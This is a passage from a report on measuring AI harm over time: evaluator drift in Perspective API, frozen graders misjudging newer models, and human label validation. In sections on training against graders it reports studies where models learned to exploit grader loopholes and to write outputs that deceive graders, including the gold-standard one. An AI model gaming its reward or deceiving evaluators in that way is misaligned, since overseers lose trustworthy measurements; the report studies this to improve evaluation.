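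The twelve models that text-curie-001 overtook all had toxic fractions between 9.1% and 10.5%, so its drop from 10.7% to 9.0% moved it past all of them. If 22% of HELM's 1,000 prompts counted as toxic, as in the full dataset, each fraction is based on about 1,100 continuations and has a sampling error of nearly 2 points either way. Sampling error can't explain the drop, since both versions of Perspective scored the same texts, but it made the order of these models uncertain under either version.

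When a scorer becomes more lenient, methods tested later have an advantage over those tested earlier. UDDIA is a method for making a model's output less toxic, and its developers copied the scores of competing methods from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored UDDIA's outputs only a few months after its release, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. After they re-scored all the methods, however, UDDIA looked worse relative to its competitors than it had in the original comparison.

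### Old prompt labels with new continuation scores

Researchers who use RealToxicityPrompts usually download it with its 2020 prompt scores and send only their own model's continuations to Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues compared this mixed procedure with two consistent ones, one using only old scores and the other only new scores. The table gives their results for text-curie-001.

| Prompt scores | Continuation scores | Toxic fraction, toxic prompts | Toxic fraction, non-toxic prompts |
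|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Old | New | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| New | New | 12.8% | 2.1% |

The first drop occurs because the newer version of Perspective scores fewer continuations as toxic. Updating the prompt scores as well raises the toxic fraction in both groups, even though it only moves prompts from one group to the other and doesn't change any continuation's score.

In the full dataset, about 10,000 prompts move from the toxic group to the non-toxic group. They tend to be milder than the prompts that remain in the toxic group but still provoke more toxic continuations than a typical non-toxic prompt, so the averages for both groups go up. With the full dataset's proportions of toxic prompts, 22% before and 12% after, the toxic fraction over all prompts is between 3.3% and 3.4% in both cases.

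The mixed procedure makes a model look less toxic because it scores the continuations with the more lenient version but leaves thousands of mild prompts in the toxic group. Pozzobon and colleagues call it incorrect and regard the all-new scores as the right measurement. The all-new scores are consistent with each other, but they can't be compared with the published ones. The rise from 10.7% to 12.8% would suggest that text-curie-001 had become more toxic, even though its text had not changed and the new scorer was more lenient. To compare two models fairly, researchers need to use the same prompts in each group and score both models' continuations with the same version of Perspective. The old prompt labels are suitable if they are used for both models.

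### One tool as filter and grader

Hartmann and colleagues also found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective to filter training data. They cite reports in which Google and DeepMind describe removing Perspective-flagged text before training a model. If researchers then test that model with Perspective, the same errors affect both the training data and the test.

According to the research that Hartmann and colleagues review, Perspective flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses hate speech that contains no obvious insult. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful. The scorer catches 60 of these, misses the other 40, which are politely worded, and wrongly flags 30 harmless texts in dialect. If filtering the training data removes nine tenths of everything the scorer would flag and nothing else, the measured rate falls from 9% to 0.9%,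 but the true rate falls only from 10% to 4.6% because the 40 politely worded texts remain.

Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on qualitative evidence and have not measured the size of this effect in real models. Having people judge the outputs is one way to limit the effect. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) relied mainly on human ratings and reported Perspective scores for consistency with earlier work.

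*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tested DExperts, a method that steers a model's word choices with two small models, one trained on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. The test has a related overlap, since the comments came from a Jigsaw dataset and Jigsaw's Perspective graded the results. Toxic outputs fell from 4.2% to 0.0% on RealToxicityPrompts. On prompts designed to draw out implicit hate speech, 1.5% of outputs still counted as toxic. Since Perspective often misses such speech, the true rates may be higher.

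### What the stored scores can and can't do

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and to Jigsaw's changing mission. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and larger quotas in February 2026 and does not directly help users move to another service. It has not released the weights of the production models, so users can't run a copy themselves.

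Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective scores for 77 public datasets. Between May and August 2026 they submitted about 6.2 million texts and obtained scores for 5.9 million. For each text, the archive contains six attribute scores, an identifier linking it to the original dataset, and the query time. It doesn't contain the texts, and some from online platforms may no longer be available. Perspective gives no version number, so the query time is the only indication of which version produced a score.

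The archive preserves Perspective's scores for a fixed set of texts from shortly before its shutdown. Researchers can use it to study the scorer's biases, to measure how much its scores for RealToxicityPrompts have changed since 2020 and 2023, or to see where a successor's scores differ. They can't use it to score a new model's outputs, because those texts aren't in the archive. A toxicity series based on Perspective can therefore only include models whose outputs are scored by 31 December 2026.

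The archive also can't be used to update old results unless it includes the texts that were scored. HELM's continuations aren't among the 77 datasets. HELM's maintainers have published them, so anyone with access can re-score them, but only until the closure.

Someone could train a new classifier to reproduce the 5.9 million scores, but it would learn Perspective's mistakes along with its correct judgments. After the closure, nobody could check how closely the classifier matches Perspective on text from newer models, which is the text it would have to score to continue the series.

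### Replacing Perspective with a pinned open model

For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight classifiers with clear version numbers, along with human labels where possible. Downloading such a classifier and recording its version, settings and threshold protects a team from unannounced retraining and from the service shutting down. OpenAI's moderation service offers neither protection, because OpenAI hosts it and users reach it through an alias.

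Pinning a classifier doesn't make it accurate. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so it measures largely the same kind of toxicity as Perspective. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. It covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a definition of harm in their prompt, which makes them more flexible, but the team has to pin the prompt as well. Fixing the weights of Llama Guard 3 would also preserve its high false positive rate.

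A downloadable grader is also easier to misuse as a filter for training data. A developer who wants an independent measurement has to keep the grader out of data filtering and training, whether or not its weights are open.

Switching to another classifier also changes the scale, so the team has to either rescore stored outputs from the older models or end the old series.

Language keeps changing after a classifier's weights are fixed, so an old version may miss new slurs and coded insults. Hartmann and colleagues accept this as a good reason to retrain Perspective, but they object that Jigsaw did it without version numbers or a way to keep using the old model. An open project can publish each update as a new version and keep the previous one available, so users can run both on the same texts and measure the difference.

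## Why a frozen grader can misjudge newer models

A frozen grader will give a stored response practically the same score next year as it does today, but it may be less accurate on next year's model than on today's. This would be *differential error*, which means that a grader's error rates differ between the systems being compared.

### Equal harm, different scores

Suppose two generations of a model each write 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful. A frozen grader wrongly flags 2% of the harmless responses from each. It catches 90% of the older model's harmful responses but only 60% of the newer model's, because the newer model writes in an unfamiliar style.

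| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 18 | 18 |
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Measured rate | 10.8% | 7.8% |

The measured rate falls by more than a quarter with no gain in safety. The newer model could be worse than the older one and still have a lower measured rate. With a TPR of 60%, its true rate would have to reach 15.2% before the measured rate returned to 10.8%.

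When error rates differ, the change in the measured rate has three parts:

q₂ − q₁ = (TPR₁ − FPR₁)(p₂ − p₁) + (TPR₂ − TPR₁)p₂ + (FPR₂ − FPR₁)(1 − p₂)

The first part is the true change, somewhat reduced, and the other two come from the grader. In the example, only the second part is nonzero, at −0.30 × 0.10, or −3 points. At a prevalence of 10%, a 3.3-point rise in the FPR would cancel the effect of the 30-point drop in the TPR, and at a prevalence of 1%, a 0.3-point rise would be enough.

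A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different harm rates when the true rates are the same. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each system's responses are harmful, and the grader classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. It still reports a harm rate of 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on A's responses, compared with 90% and 30% on B's.

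The same error rates can reverse a safety ranking. If B improved to a true rate of 40% while A stayed at 50%, the grader would report 54% for B and 46% for A. The grader would rank B as safer only if B's true rate were more than 23 points below A's.

Chouldechova and colleagues also point to published results in which two graders ranked the same models in opposite orders. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a jailbreak on two Anthropic models. Its success rates were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% according to a grader based on ChatGPT. The rates alone don't show which order is right. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that an older model, Claude 2.1, had a distinctive way of responding safely that both kinds of grader often marked as harmful. They rarely saw this mistake with other models.

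### Unfamiliar style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of style directly in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewrites, and their labels matched the original labels in at least 99% of cases. Four frozen graders scored the originals and the rewrites. The table compares the original responses with the stories, and its last column applies the error rates to a set in which 10% of responses are harmful.

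| Grader | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Measured rate if 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 28.6% → 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 14.0% → 6.6% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 20.6% → 14.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 20.4% → 26.0% |

If a new model wrote more of its responses as stories than its predecessor did, three of these graders would rate it safer and the fourth would rate it more harmful. The test used only 50 responses of each kind, so Llama Guard 3's rise in false positives comes from three responses. The HarmBench classifier's additional misses come from twelve, which is harder to attribute to chance. Not every change of style matters, since turning the responses into bulleted lists changed no grader's share of missed harm by more than 2 points.

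An apology can affect a grader's verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) had eleven models choose the safer of two answers and found that, for nine of the models, adding an apologetic opening to one answer changed that answer's win rate by more than 2%. Most of the changes were probably modest, but developers do adjust how their models apologise and refuse, so the effect could easily appear with a new release.

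### Longer and more capable answers

HarmBench found that measured success rates fell as the tested models were allowed to write longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the grader caused the drop, since adding text to the end of a harmful response shouldn't make it harmless unless the model takes back what it wrote. *Safer or Luckier?* found, however, that making an answer wordier without changing its meaning changed win rates by less than 2.5%, so wordiness itself is probably a minor problem. In an ordinary long response, though, the harmful passage may be a small part of the text or may come after the point where the grader's input ends.

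Answers from more capable models seem to be harder to grade, although the best evidence comes from mathematics. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained graders on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. For each problem, the grader had to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. In all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods, the grader was less accurate on the newer models' answers. Graders trained on the newer models' answers were up to 7.6 percentage points more accurate on them.

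Part of the loss may come from the choice of problems. Singh and colleagues could use a problem only if the model got it right at least once and wrong at least once in 20 attempts. This rule removed many easy problems from the newer models' test, which probably made it harder.

The graders trained on newer answers were also nearly as accurate on old answers as the graders trained on old answers, and sometimes more accurate. This is a reason to update a grader. But updating it brings back evaluator drift, so a team that wants a continuous series has to deal with either drift or a frozen grader that may misjudge newer models.

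A new model can also know more than the grader. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using some of the models as graders and treating each grader's own answers as the answer key. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones.

Suppose a grader answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. An older model gets 50 right, all of them among those 70. Both are wrong on the other 30 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of these, the average that Kim and colleagues found, the grader accepts 18 of the older model's wrong answers, and the model's measured accuracy is 68%. A newer model gets 90 right, including all 70 that the grader answers correctly. The grader rejects the other 20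 correct answers and, at the same 60% rate, accepts 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so the newer model's measured accuracy is 76%. Measured accuracy therefore rises by 8 points when real accuracy rises by 40.

Safety graders usually work without an answer key, so a grader that can't tell whether a set of technical instructions would work may misjudge a model that can. This matters most for the dangerous capabilities that developers worry about in newer models.

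### Subtler harms and partial answers

A grader's average accuracy can fall even if its accuracy on each kind of harm stays the same. Suppose it catches 95% of explicit threats but only 50% of subtle propaganda. If 80% of the older model's harmful responses are threats and 20% are propaganda, the grader's overall TPR is 86%. If safety training removes most of the threats, and the newer model's harmful responses are 20% threats and 80% propaganda, the TPR drops to 59%.

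Graders seem to have more trouble with subtle harms. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them less reliable when the criteria were subjective or the category of harm was nuanced or regulated. The study measured how well graders agreed with themselves and with one another, without a reference answer, so it doesn't give their error rates.

Rewriting the grader's instructions may not solve the problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders by giving them new information or a different definition of safety. They could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with their built-in standards. A team that adds a new kind of harm to its policy therefore can't assume an old grader will apply the policy as written.

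Newer models may also give a partial answer where older ones refused, and graders' instructions differ on how to score such answers. The prompt in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) counts any substantive answer to a forbidden request as a failure, even one with a warning. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses a 0-to-5 scale that separates a refusal with general information nobody could act on (4) from a refusal that leaks useful details (3).

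Suppose an older model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 10. The newer model also complies with 10, but it refuses only 50 and answers the other 40 with harmless general information. Under the strict instructions, the measured harm rate rises from 10% to 50%. With the graded scale and a cut-off between 3 and 4, it stays at 10%. A grader can also underestimate harm. If those 40 replies instead begin with a refusal and then give useful details, a grader that reacts mainly to refusals would still report 10%, when the true rate is 50%. These figures are hypothetical, and neither paper measured how much partial answers change a grader's error rates.

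### Graders that resemble the graded model

Language models tend to give higher scores to models whose answers resemble their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's similarity to the grader and the score the grader gave it. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models also tend to resemble strong graders, but it remained significant after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated weaker models most when those models came from the same company or family as the grader.

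Separating favouritism from real quality requires a separate judgment of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human ratings to estimate how much a grader favours itself and related models. All three studies concern knowledge or general answer quality, so they don't show how much similarity affects harm scores.

Models can still become more or less similar to the grader from one generation to the next, for example when a developer trains its next model on text generated by models in the grader's family. Kim and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more, even when the models come from different companies. If a new model and the grader both wrongly classify some kind of harmful response as harmless, the new model may write more such responses, and the grader will pass them.

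### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit, tested safety graders against people on a larger scale. The researchers gave 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both directly and through several kinds of jailbreak. People rated 6,642 of the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and responses rated 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, the harmful-or-harmless labels agreed in 95% of cases.

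The four graders were Aegis Guard, the Llama-based HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3 and JailJudge. For the main accuracy test, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would give 50%. The paper reports the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Accuracy depended on the model, and responses from the two smaller models were slightly harder to grade on average than those from the two larger ones. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. This 13-point gap is direct but not strong evidence that the classifier's error rate differs between models, because the test had only about 137 responses for each combination of model and attack method. A gap of this size is close to what chance could produce, and the paper picked it out as a striking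 case.

Accuracy also varied between individual requests and between categories of harm, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which graders did best, average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of that rise is probably luck, since they used the same results to choose the requests. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

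The paper concludes that graders are on average only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial safety tests. That conclusion is too broad, because people labelled only responses that the downloadable StrongREJECT grader had already marked as harmful. The sample therefore left out plain refusals, which make up most responses and are easy to grade. The harmless responses it did include were all ones that StrongREJECT had misjudged, so other graders were likely to misjudge them too. The audit also can't show how much harm the graders miss among the responses that StrongREJECT marked as harmless.

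Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses is a fair way to test whether graders can tell them apart, but it doesn't measure their accuracy on the actual mix. The paper's counts and percentages for the full set don't match, though its other figures suggest that people considered only about 22% of the 6,642 responses harmful. On that mix, a grader that called every response harmless would be right about 78% of the time.

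A grader can do as badly on flagged responses as the audit reports and still be accurate overall. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, which the grader always labels correctly. Of the other 100, 22 are harmful, and the grader flags 55% of the harmful ones and 45% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy over all 1,000 responses is 95.5%, but it flags about 47 responses when only 22 are harmful, so the measured harm rate is 4.7% and the true rate is 2.2%. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust harm rates from jailbreak tests, but it doesn't show that graders are wrong about half of all responses.

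### Training against the grader

Developers often use a grader's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher. If they then evaluate the model with the same grader or a closely related one, harm that the grader misses can survive training and go undetected in the evaluation. The same can happen when developers use Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the results. The training itself then lowers the grader's TPR. Suppose the grader catches 90 of 100 harmful responses, and training removes 81 of those 90 but none of the other 10. The grader catches 9 of the 19 that remain, so its TPR has fallen from 90% to 47%.

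Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model learns from a grader in 814 training runs. They taught small models to answer factual questions or to abstain when unsure. When a grader wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised that answer but didn't apply the mistake to other questions. A mistake about a whole type of question did spread to new questions of that type. One grader rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the trained model refused to answer 98% of new questions about them. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the loss. A safety grader that always passes a certain type of harmful response could leave a similar gap, though Yue and Vance didn't test this.

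A frozen grader can remain accurate for one model and fail for the next because models don't find every weakness in it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures exploitation as the increase, since training began, in the share of outputs that the grader accepts but that are wrong according to a reference answer. One test used a grader deliberately built to accept any answer that lacked the required formatting. A model that sometimes wrote such answers began to exploit the flaw after the grader had accepted about 300 of them. Another model produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw.

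The usual answer is a *held-out grader*, one that played no part in training. It can expose gains that are specific to the training grader, as a second feature extractor does for image generators trained on Inception features. New test questions alone aren't enough. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) tests its trained model on held-out questions but scores the answers with the same grader that supplied the reward, so the test can't rule out that the gains are specific to that grader.

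*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) evaluates its trained models with GPT-OSS-120B, which it used only for evaluation. Some of those models were trained with Qwen2.5-3B as the grader and others with GPT-OSS-20B. The check is more independent for the models trained with the Qwen grader, because the two GPT-OSS models are closely related.

A held-out grader can also give some reassurance in a safety study. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to reward models during training and to measure how harmful their answers were afterwards. The researchers re-scored the answers to 300 requests with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from another family. Chance-corrected agreement between the two graders was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and the comparisons between models came out the same. If the trained models had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to Claude, DeepSeek's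 scores should have differed from Claude's.

However, weaknesses that both graders share would remain hidden. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against two kinds of grader and evaluated them with a third, stronger one that served as the gold standard. Models trained against ordinary graders did much worse than models trained against graders that reason before giving a verdict. But the second group did well by learning to write outputs that deceive graders, including the gold-standard one. These outputs also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that language models grade.

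*A Coin Flip for Safety* found shared errors among safety graders too. On responses that all the other graders had misjudged, three of the graders were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. So a held-out grader may agree with the training grader about a trend because both are making the same mistake, although if they disagree, the developer knows at least one of them is wrong.

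## Human labels as the standard, and how that standard moves

Two graders can agree on a trend because they make the same mistake, so checking a grader requires human labels. Usually, people label a sample of the outputs the grader scored (the *validation set*), and the team treats their labels as correct. Checking a trend this way relies on the labels meaning the same thing at both dates, but raters can become stricter, and organisations revise their definitions of harm.

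### Building a validation set

Human labels first need a written definition of harm that settles borderline cases, such as a refusal that leaks useful details, before rating begins. Raters must also use the same definition that readers see. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective API's raters did not. Jigsaw's public definition says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its labelling scheme accepted either alone, so raters could label a rude joke toxic even if nobody would leave over it.

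Definitions often change once people start to apply them. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful steps in models' written reasoning, eight raters passed a screening test, labelled sentences in two groups, and then met the researchers to resolve disagreements and refine the definitions. This probably improves the final labels, but in a trend study the raters would have to recheck everything they had labelled before the change. Otherwise, the two generations of models could be labelled under different definitions.

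The human-labeled sample needs outputs from every model generation and every category of harm, because a grader's error rates can differ between them. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual raters label 3,000 outputs, 5% of the total, balanced across harm categories, languages and models.

The sample also needs outputs that the grader marked safe, since any harm it missed is among them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sampled 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had graded unsafe and 100 it had graded safe. Two of the researchers labelled all 200 without seeing which model or training method produced them or how any grader had judged them, then resolved their disagreements into one final label per response. GPT-4o-mini matched the final labels on 93% of the responses. Of its 14 errors, 13 were harmful responses it had graded safe.

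The paper concludes that its reported harm rates are mild underestimates. That holds for a model with about half of its responses flagged, as in the sample. If the grader instead flags 100 of 1,000 responses from a safer model, and is still wrong about 1% of flagged responses and 13% of unflagged ones, then 99 of the flagged responses and 117 of the other 900 are harmful. The grader has caught 99 of 216 harmful responses, a TPR of 46%, while the unweighted sample suggests 88%. A team that samples flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates therefore has to weight them by their real proportions before computing error rates. A safer model would probably have less missed harm among its unflagged responses, so each model generation needs its own sample.

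Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a response, because someone who expects the new model to be safer may judge it more kindly. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three raters scored 150 responses and saw only the user's message and the response, not the model, the stage of training or the grader's score. Mixing the generations in random order within each batch also helps, because if the raters become stricter halfway through, the change affects both generations about equally.

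Several people should label each output, with a fixed rule for resolving disagreements. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 40% chance of calling a borderline response harmful. The response will be labeled harmful 35% of the time under majority rule, but 78% of the time if one vote is enough. A team that changed the rule between generations could mistake the effect for a change in the model.

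Extra raters also improve accuracy somewhat. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared non-experts' labels of adult content with specialists' labels. A majority vote of three raters caught 4.0 percentage points more of the violating content than a single rater, and its false positive rate was 2.8 points lower. *IndicSafe* left the final decision to a senior reviewer. A team that stores each person's label can later change the rule for choosing the final label.

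### Agreement and error rates

*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two raters, or a grader and a person, give the same label. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

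In the following hypothetical example, people have labelled 1,000 responses from each of two model generations, and a grader has scored the same responses.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 25 | 5 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 25 | 26 |
| Raw agreement | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| True positive rate | 50% | 50% |
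| False positive rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The grader misses half of the older model's harmful responses but still agrees with people 95% of the time, because 925 of the 1,000 responses are harmless and the grader labels them so. On the newer model, raw agreement rises and kappa falls by half. Both changes occur because harmful responses have become rarer, while the grader's error rates have stayed the same.

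Real harm labels can also have high agreement but a low kappa. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two linguistics students decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They agreed on 85% of them, but kappa was only 0.46. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, so one answer must have been much more common than the other. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports raw agreement next to chance-corrected measures for this reason.

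*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results and reports alternatives that are less affected when one label is rare. One is prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which equals twice the raw agreement minus one when there are two possible labels. PABAK would give the grader in the table 0.90 on the older model and hide the missed harm as much as raw agreement does.

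*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that agreement measures are unsuitable for choosing a grader because they describe how consistent two sources are, not how accurate one of them is. It favours balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of harmless outputs the grader correctly leaves unflagged. In the table, balanced accuracy is about 74% for both generations, so the fall in harm doesn't affect it. But an average can hide a trade-off between missed harm and false alarms, as it did when Llama Guard 2 replaced Llama Guard 1 on biased text. A claim about a trend needs separate TPR and FPR figures for each generation, because a change in either can change the measured harm rate. A team can also use these figures to correct that rate.

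These estimates need many harmful examples. If only 10 of the labelled responses are harmful and the grader catches 5, its true TPR could be from about 20% to 80%. Even with 100 harmful responses, the uncertainty is about 10 points either way.

One benchmark for a grader is how well people agree with one another. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two language-model graders with three people on 80 examples and found that the graders agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed among themselves. But Tian and colleagues point out that raters can agree and still be wrong, for instance when they all misread the policy in the same way. Pinterest therefore measures both its raters' consistency, using kappa, and their correctness, using a reference set labelled by specialists.

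### Voters who became harder to please

Human judgments can change a lot while the models stay the same. The best evidence comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, which found that rejections rose for 17 of 18 unchanged models. The study analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both by voting "both are bad". It used only fixed model versions and compared each pair only with itself at other dates, so the arrival of better or worse models couldn't create a trend.

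For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes both early and late, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Changes in the recorded features of the prompts, in how providers ran the models and in the website's design didn't explain the rise. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

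The researchers then tested whether they could remove the drift. For each of the eighteen models with the most data, they estimated the month-by-month change from pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. If a model's rejections rose by 10 points and those of the other frozen pairs rose by 9, only 1 point would remain. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, and frozen models judged in the same months were enough to measure it.

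Choices between two answers were steadier. During 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so a ranking based on those votes would not have shown that standards were rising. The rejection rate would have misled anyone tracking it. Across all votes it was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

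The Arena volunteers judged general quality without a definition of "bad", and they wrote their own prompts, which the data don't include. The data also can't show whether the volunteers' standards rose or they read more closely. People who label harm usually follow written instructions, and they can label the same stored response twice, so their standards may drift much less. Sunkavalli reports that two trained raters of English essays differed in average strictness by about 1% of the scale, while language-model graders spread over 15% to 33% of it, but this compares raters with each other, not over time. The Arena study is therefore a good reason to test whether experts' harm labels drift, but it can't show how much they drift or in which direction.

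### Different days, rarer harm and new panels

A rater's standard can shift from one day to another. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) asked people which examples of a common phrasing in research papers they found annoying. For recent papers, one rater marked 5.6% of the examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the rater labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. The items also included 80 hidden repeats. Two of this rater's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to confirm the shift. Hidden repeats are a good check on raters, but a rare label needs many more of them.

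Safety improvements could change how people label responses. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, participants who saw fewer clear symptoms began to count milder ones as mental illness, though the effect was small. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes evidence that people searching for something rare can become either more or less willing to report it, depending partly on whether they receive feedback after each answer. Neither paper is about AI, but raters would also see fewer harmful responses as models became safer. A team can guard against shifts in labelling by keeping the share of probably harmful responses about the same in each batch and weighting the results afterwards.

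These problems matter most when people's ratings are the metric itself. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families and collected 82,256 harm ratings from people who didn't know which model had answered. The attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

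Seventeen people rated the older models, and twelve rated the newer ones in a later round. Ford and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences between individual raters, but it can't fully separate a change in the AI models from a change in the whole panel. The standard errors for comparisons with GPT-4o are about 0.06 for other older models and 0.24 for newer ones.

A general rise in strictness can't be the whole explanation, because it would have pushed all four families up, and two went down. So it is fairly safe to say that the GPT and Claude models got worse relative to the other two families on these prompts. How much any one family changed is much less certain, partly because the paper gives conflicting figures for some older models, such as success rates of both 4% and 30% for GPT-4o on text prompts. Showing the second panel some of the stored responses from the first round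 would have tested directly whether the raters' standard had changed.

### Stricter raters, revised policies and lasting disagreement

If human raters labelled a response harmless in 2024 and harmful in 2026, they may be applying the same definition more strictly. The organisation may also have revised its definition, or the 2026 panel may include more people from a group that has always judged such responses more harshly.

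A policy revision can change many labels at once. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a collection of posts about hostility between men and women from the platform RedNotes, labelled by 20 expert moderators. When the moderation policy changed, 10,000 posts, a fifth of the collection, got a different label although their content was the same. Small edits can also change labels. *CoPE* (2025) uses the same content labelled under many versions of each policy. One edit moved a group from protected to unprotected in a hate speech policy, which can reverse the label of any post attacking that group.

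Borrowing a labelled dataset can also mean adopting a different definition of what is unsafe. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) shows images that an existing dataset had labelled as illegal activity, sexual content or violence, but that didn't violate its own policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a different rubric to PKU-SafeRLHF, a large set of labelled dialogues. Most of the labels that changed were on borderline responses, where neutrally worded facts could still help someone do harm.

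A team can separate stricter raters from a stricter policy by relabelling stored responses under both the old and new definitions of harmful, preferably with different people applying each one. Suppose the original raters called 100 of 1,000 responses harmful, and today's raters call 120 harmful under the old definition and 170 under the new one. Of the 70 additional harmful labels, the change of raters accounts for 20 and the new definition for 50. Pinterest's specialists relabel the reference set only under the new policy and compare the result with the old labels, so the difference can include both effects.

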